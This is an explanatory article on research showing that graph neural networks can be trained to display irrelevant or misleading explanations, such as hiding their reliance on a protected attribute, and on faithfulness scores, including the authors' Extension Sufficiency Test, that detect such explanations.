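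The theorem shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it. An equally accurate network could instead use green for 1 and violet for 0. Training with several seeds might therefore expose the problem, if the same node appeared as the explanation for opposite labels. A weight-randomisation test probably wouldn't expose it, because the choice between green and violet depends on what the extractor learned.

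### Making a network show a chosen explanation

Azzolin and colleagues then tested whether someone who controls the training could deliberately make a network display irrelevant nodes as its explanation. They used three types of network and four datasets, and chose the explanations to display for each dataset: green or violet nodes for the coloured nodes, background patches for handwritten digits, hydrogen or carbon atoms for Mutagenicity, and a comma or a full stop for short texts.

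In 11 of the 12 combinations, the networks' explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 score of at least 92%. The exception scored 59% on test texts that differed from the training data, but over 96% on texts more like it. Any loss of accuracy was small. GSAT, for example, was 79.6% accurate on Mutagenicity, compared with 80.6% after normal training. One network's accuracy on the digits rose from 42% to 95%.

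A reader would probably distrust a picture that attributed a text's sentiment to a comma, but a second experiment produced explanations that look right. Azzolin and colleagues coloured two corner patches of each digit image according to the digit. The colours stood in for a protected attribute, such as a person's ethnicity. They trained two networks to highlight the digit and its immediate surroundings while hiding any use of the colours. Both networks were almost perfectly accurate, and their explanations matched the digit with an F1 score of 99%.

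To find out what the networks used, the researchers altered the images:

| Network | Original accuracy | Colours swapped for another digit's | Digit blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 100% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| GSAT | 99.9% | 3.4% | 8.7% |

The networks needed both the digit and the colours, but their explanations showed only the digit. Human raters would probably approve of these pictures, which would also score almost perfectly against the expected explanation. The researchers revealed the problem by altering the corners because they knew where to look, but an outside auditor might not know to check there.

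### Whether this happens without manipulation

Similar explanations appeared in networks trained in the usual way, although the researchers chose settings that favoured small explanations. On the coloured nodes, SMGNN was 98.9% accurate and highlighted green and violet nodes. On the digits, it was 86.8% accurate but highlighted background patches. DIR, a type of network that the theorem doesn't cover, highlighted punctuation and common function words in the texts when it could keep only 10% of the nodes. It was still 82.5% accurate, less than two percentage points below its accuracy when it could keep 60%.

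Other networks did not have this problem. GSAT found the digits, and SMGNN highlighted emotional words in the texts. The results show that irrelevant explanations can arise by accident, but the study covers too few datasets and settings to estimate how often they do in practice.

### Which faithfulness scores detect the problem

The manipulated networks provide explanations known to be unfaithful, which are usually unavailable. Azzolin and colleagues used them to test the scores, making up to 50 alterations per explanation. For scores that measure sufficiency, they rejected an explanation if any alteration to the rest of the graph changed the prediction or made it very uncertain. For scores that measure necessity, they rejected it if the prediction stayed the same after an alteration to the explanation itself. Since all the explanations were unfaithful, a good score should lead to as many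 rejections as possible.

The table shows the percentage rejected for GSAT. "Swap" replaces the rest of the graph with part of another graph, and EST is the researchers' own score.

| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| Digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity | 21 | 5 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| Short texts | 51 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 62 |

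Each of the older scores missed most of the unfaithful explanations on at least one dataset. The coloured-node example shows why. Take a graph with five red and three blue nodes, for which the explanation is the green node and the prediction is 0:

| Alteration | Red and blue nodes left | Prediction | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the green node (Fid−) | 0 and 0 | 0 | Green is sufficient |
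| Remove the green node (Fid+) | 5 and 3 | Undecided | Green is necessary |
| Remove edges only (robust Fid−) | 5 and 3 | 0 | Green is sufficient |
| Keep green, remove three red nodes | 2 and 3 | 1 | Green is not sufficient |

With only the green node left, red and blue are tied at zero nodes, so the extractor selects green again and the explanation also passes the self-consistency check. Removing the green node disrupts the prediction because the classifier relies on it as a signal, even though it is unrelated to the label. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity scores are unsuitable for detecting this kind of failure.

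Only the last alteration in the table exposes the explanation. Their Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) looks for alterations like this one:

$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\,f(G')\big)$$

R is the explanation, G′ is any subgraph of G that contains R, and d measures how far the prediction moves. A high score is bad. In practice, the test keeps the explanation, randomly removes about half of the other nodes and then about half of the remaining edges outside the explanation, and runs the network again. It does this 50 times and reports the largest change. Most other scores average over their alterations, which can hide a rare alteration that changes the prediction a lot.

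Even so, EST rejected only about half of the unfaithful explanations on the coloured nodes. This is probably due in large part to the sampling. With five red and three blue nodes, about 14% of random removals leave more blue than red, so 50 attempts will almost certainly include one. With 60 red and 30 blue, only about one removal in 2,000 does, so 50 attempts will usually include none. When Azzolin and colleagues allowed more attempts, the share of GSAT's unfaithful explanations that EST rejected rose to about 65%.

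A score that rejected every explanation would also do well on this test, so the researchers trained other networks to highlight everything relevant to the label. EST rejected only 1% to 7% of these networks' explanations. The swap score rejected 35% to 93%, so its high rejection rates on the digits and Mutagenicity are less impressive than they look.

EST was less successful with the plausible explanations that hid the coloured corners. It rejected 54% of them for GSAT and 51% for SMGNN. Fid− rejected 45% and 51%, and Robust Fid− rejected 16% and 0%. The rates varied considerably between training runs.

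Failing EST does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because EST also relies on cut graphs, which may be out-of-distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept some false alarms so that they miss fewer unfaithful explanations. Passing doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, because the sampling may have missed an alteration that would have made it fail, or the explanation may include irrelevant parts along with the relevant ones. In the naturally trained networks, GSAT's explanations of short texts had a rejection rate of zero because they highlighted the entire graph.

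### Testing ordinary explainers with a known shortcut

Azzolin and colleagues tested only self-explainable networks, but researchers can build a similar control for GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and other methods that explain a trained network. They could attach an artificial atom to every molecule in Mutagenicity, using one type for mutagenic molecules and another for the rest. After training a network on these molecules, they would swap the two types on new molecules. If the predictions changed to match the artificial atoms, the researchers would know that the network relied on them.

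Researchers could then run each explainer on the original predictions. A faithful picture has to include the artificial atom, so one that shows only a nitro group is wrong. The atom needs a bond to the molecule because methods that score edges can't highlight an unconnected node. Its position should also vary between molecules, so that an explainer can't find it by favouring a particular position. An explainer that finds the atom can reveal one conspicuous shortcut, but may still miss one spread across many ordinary atoms.
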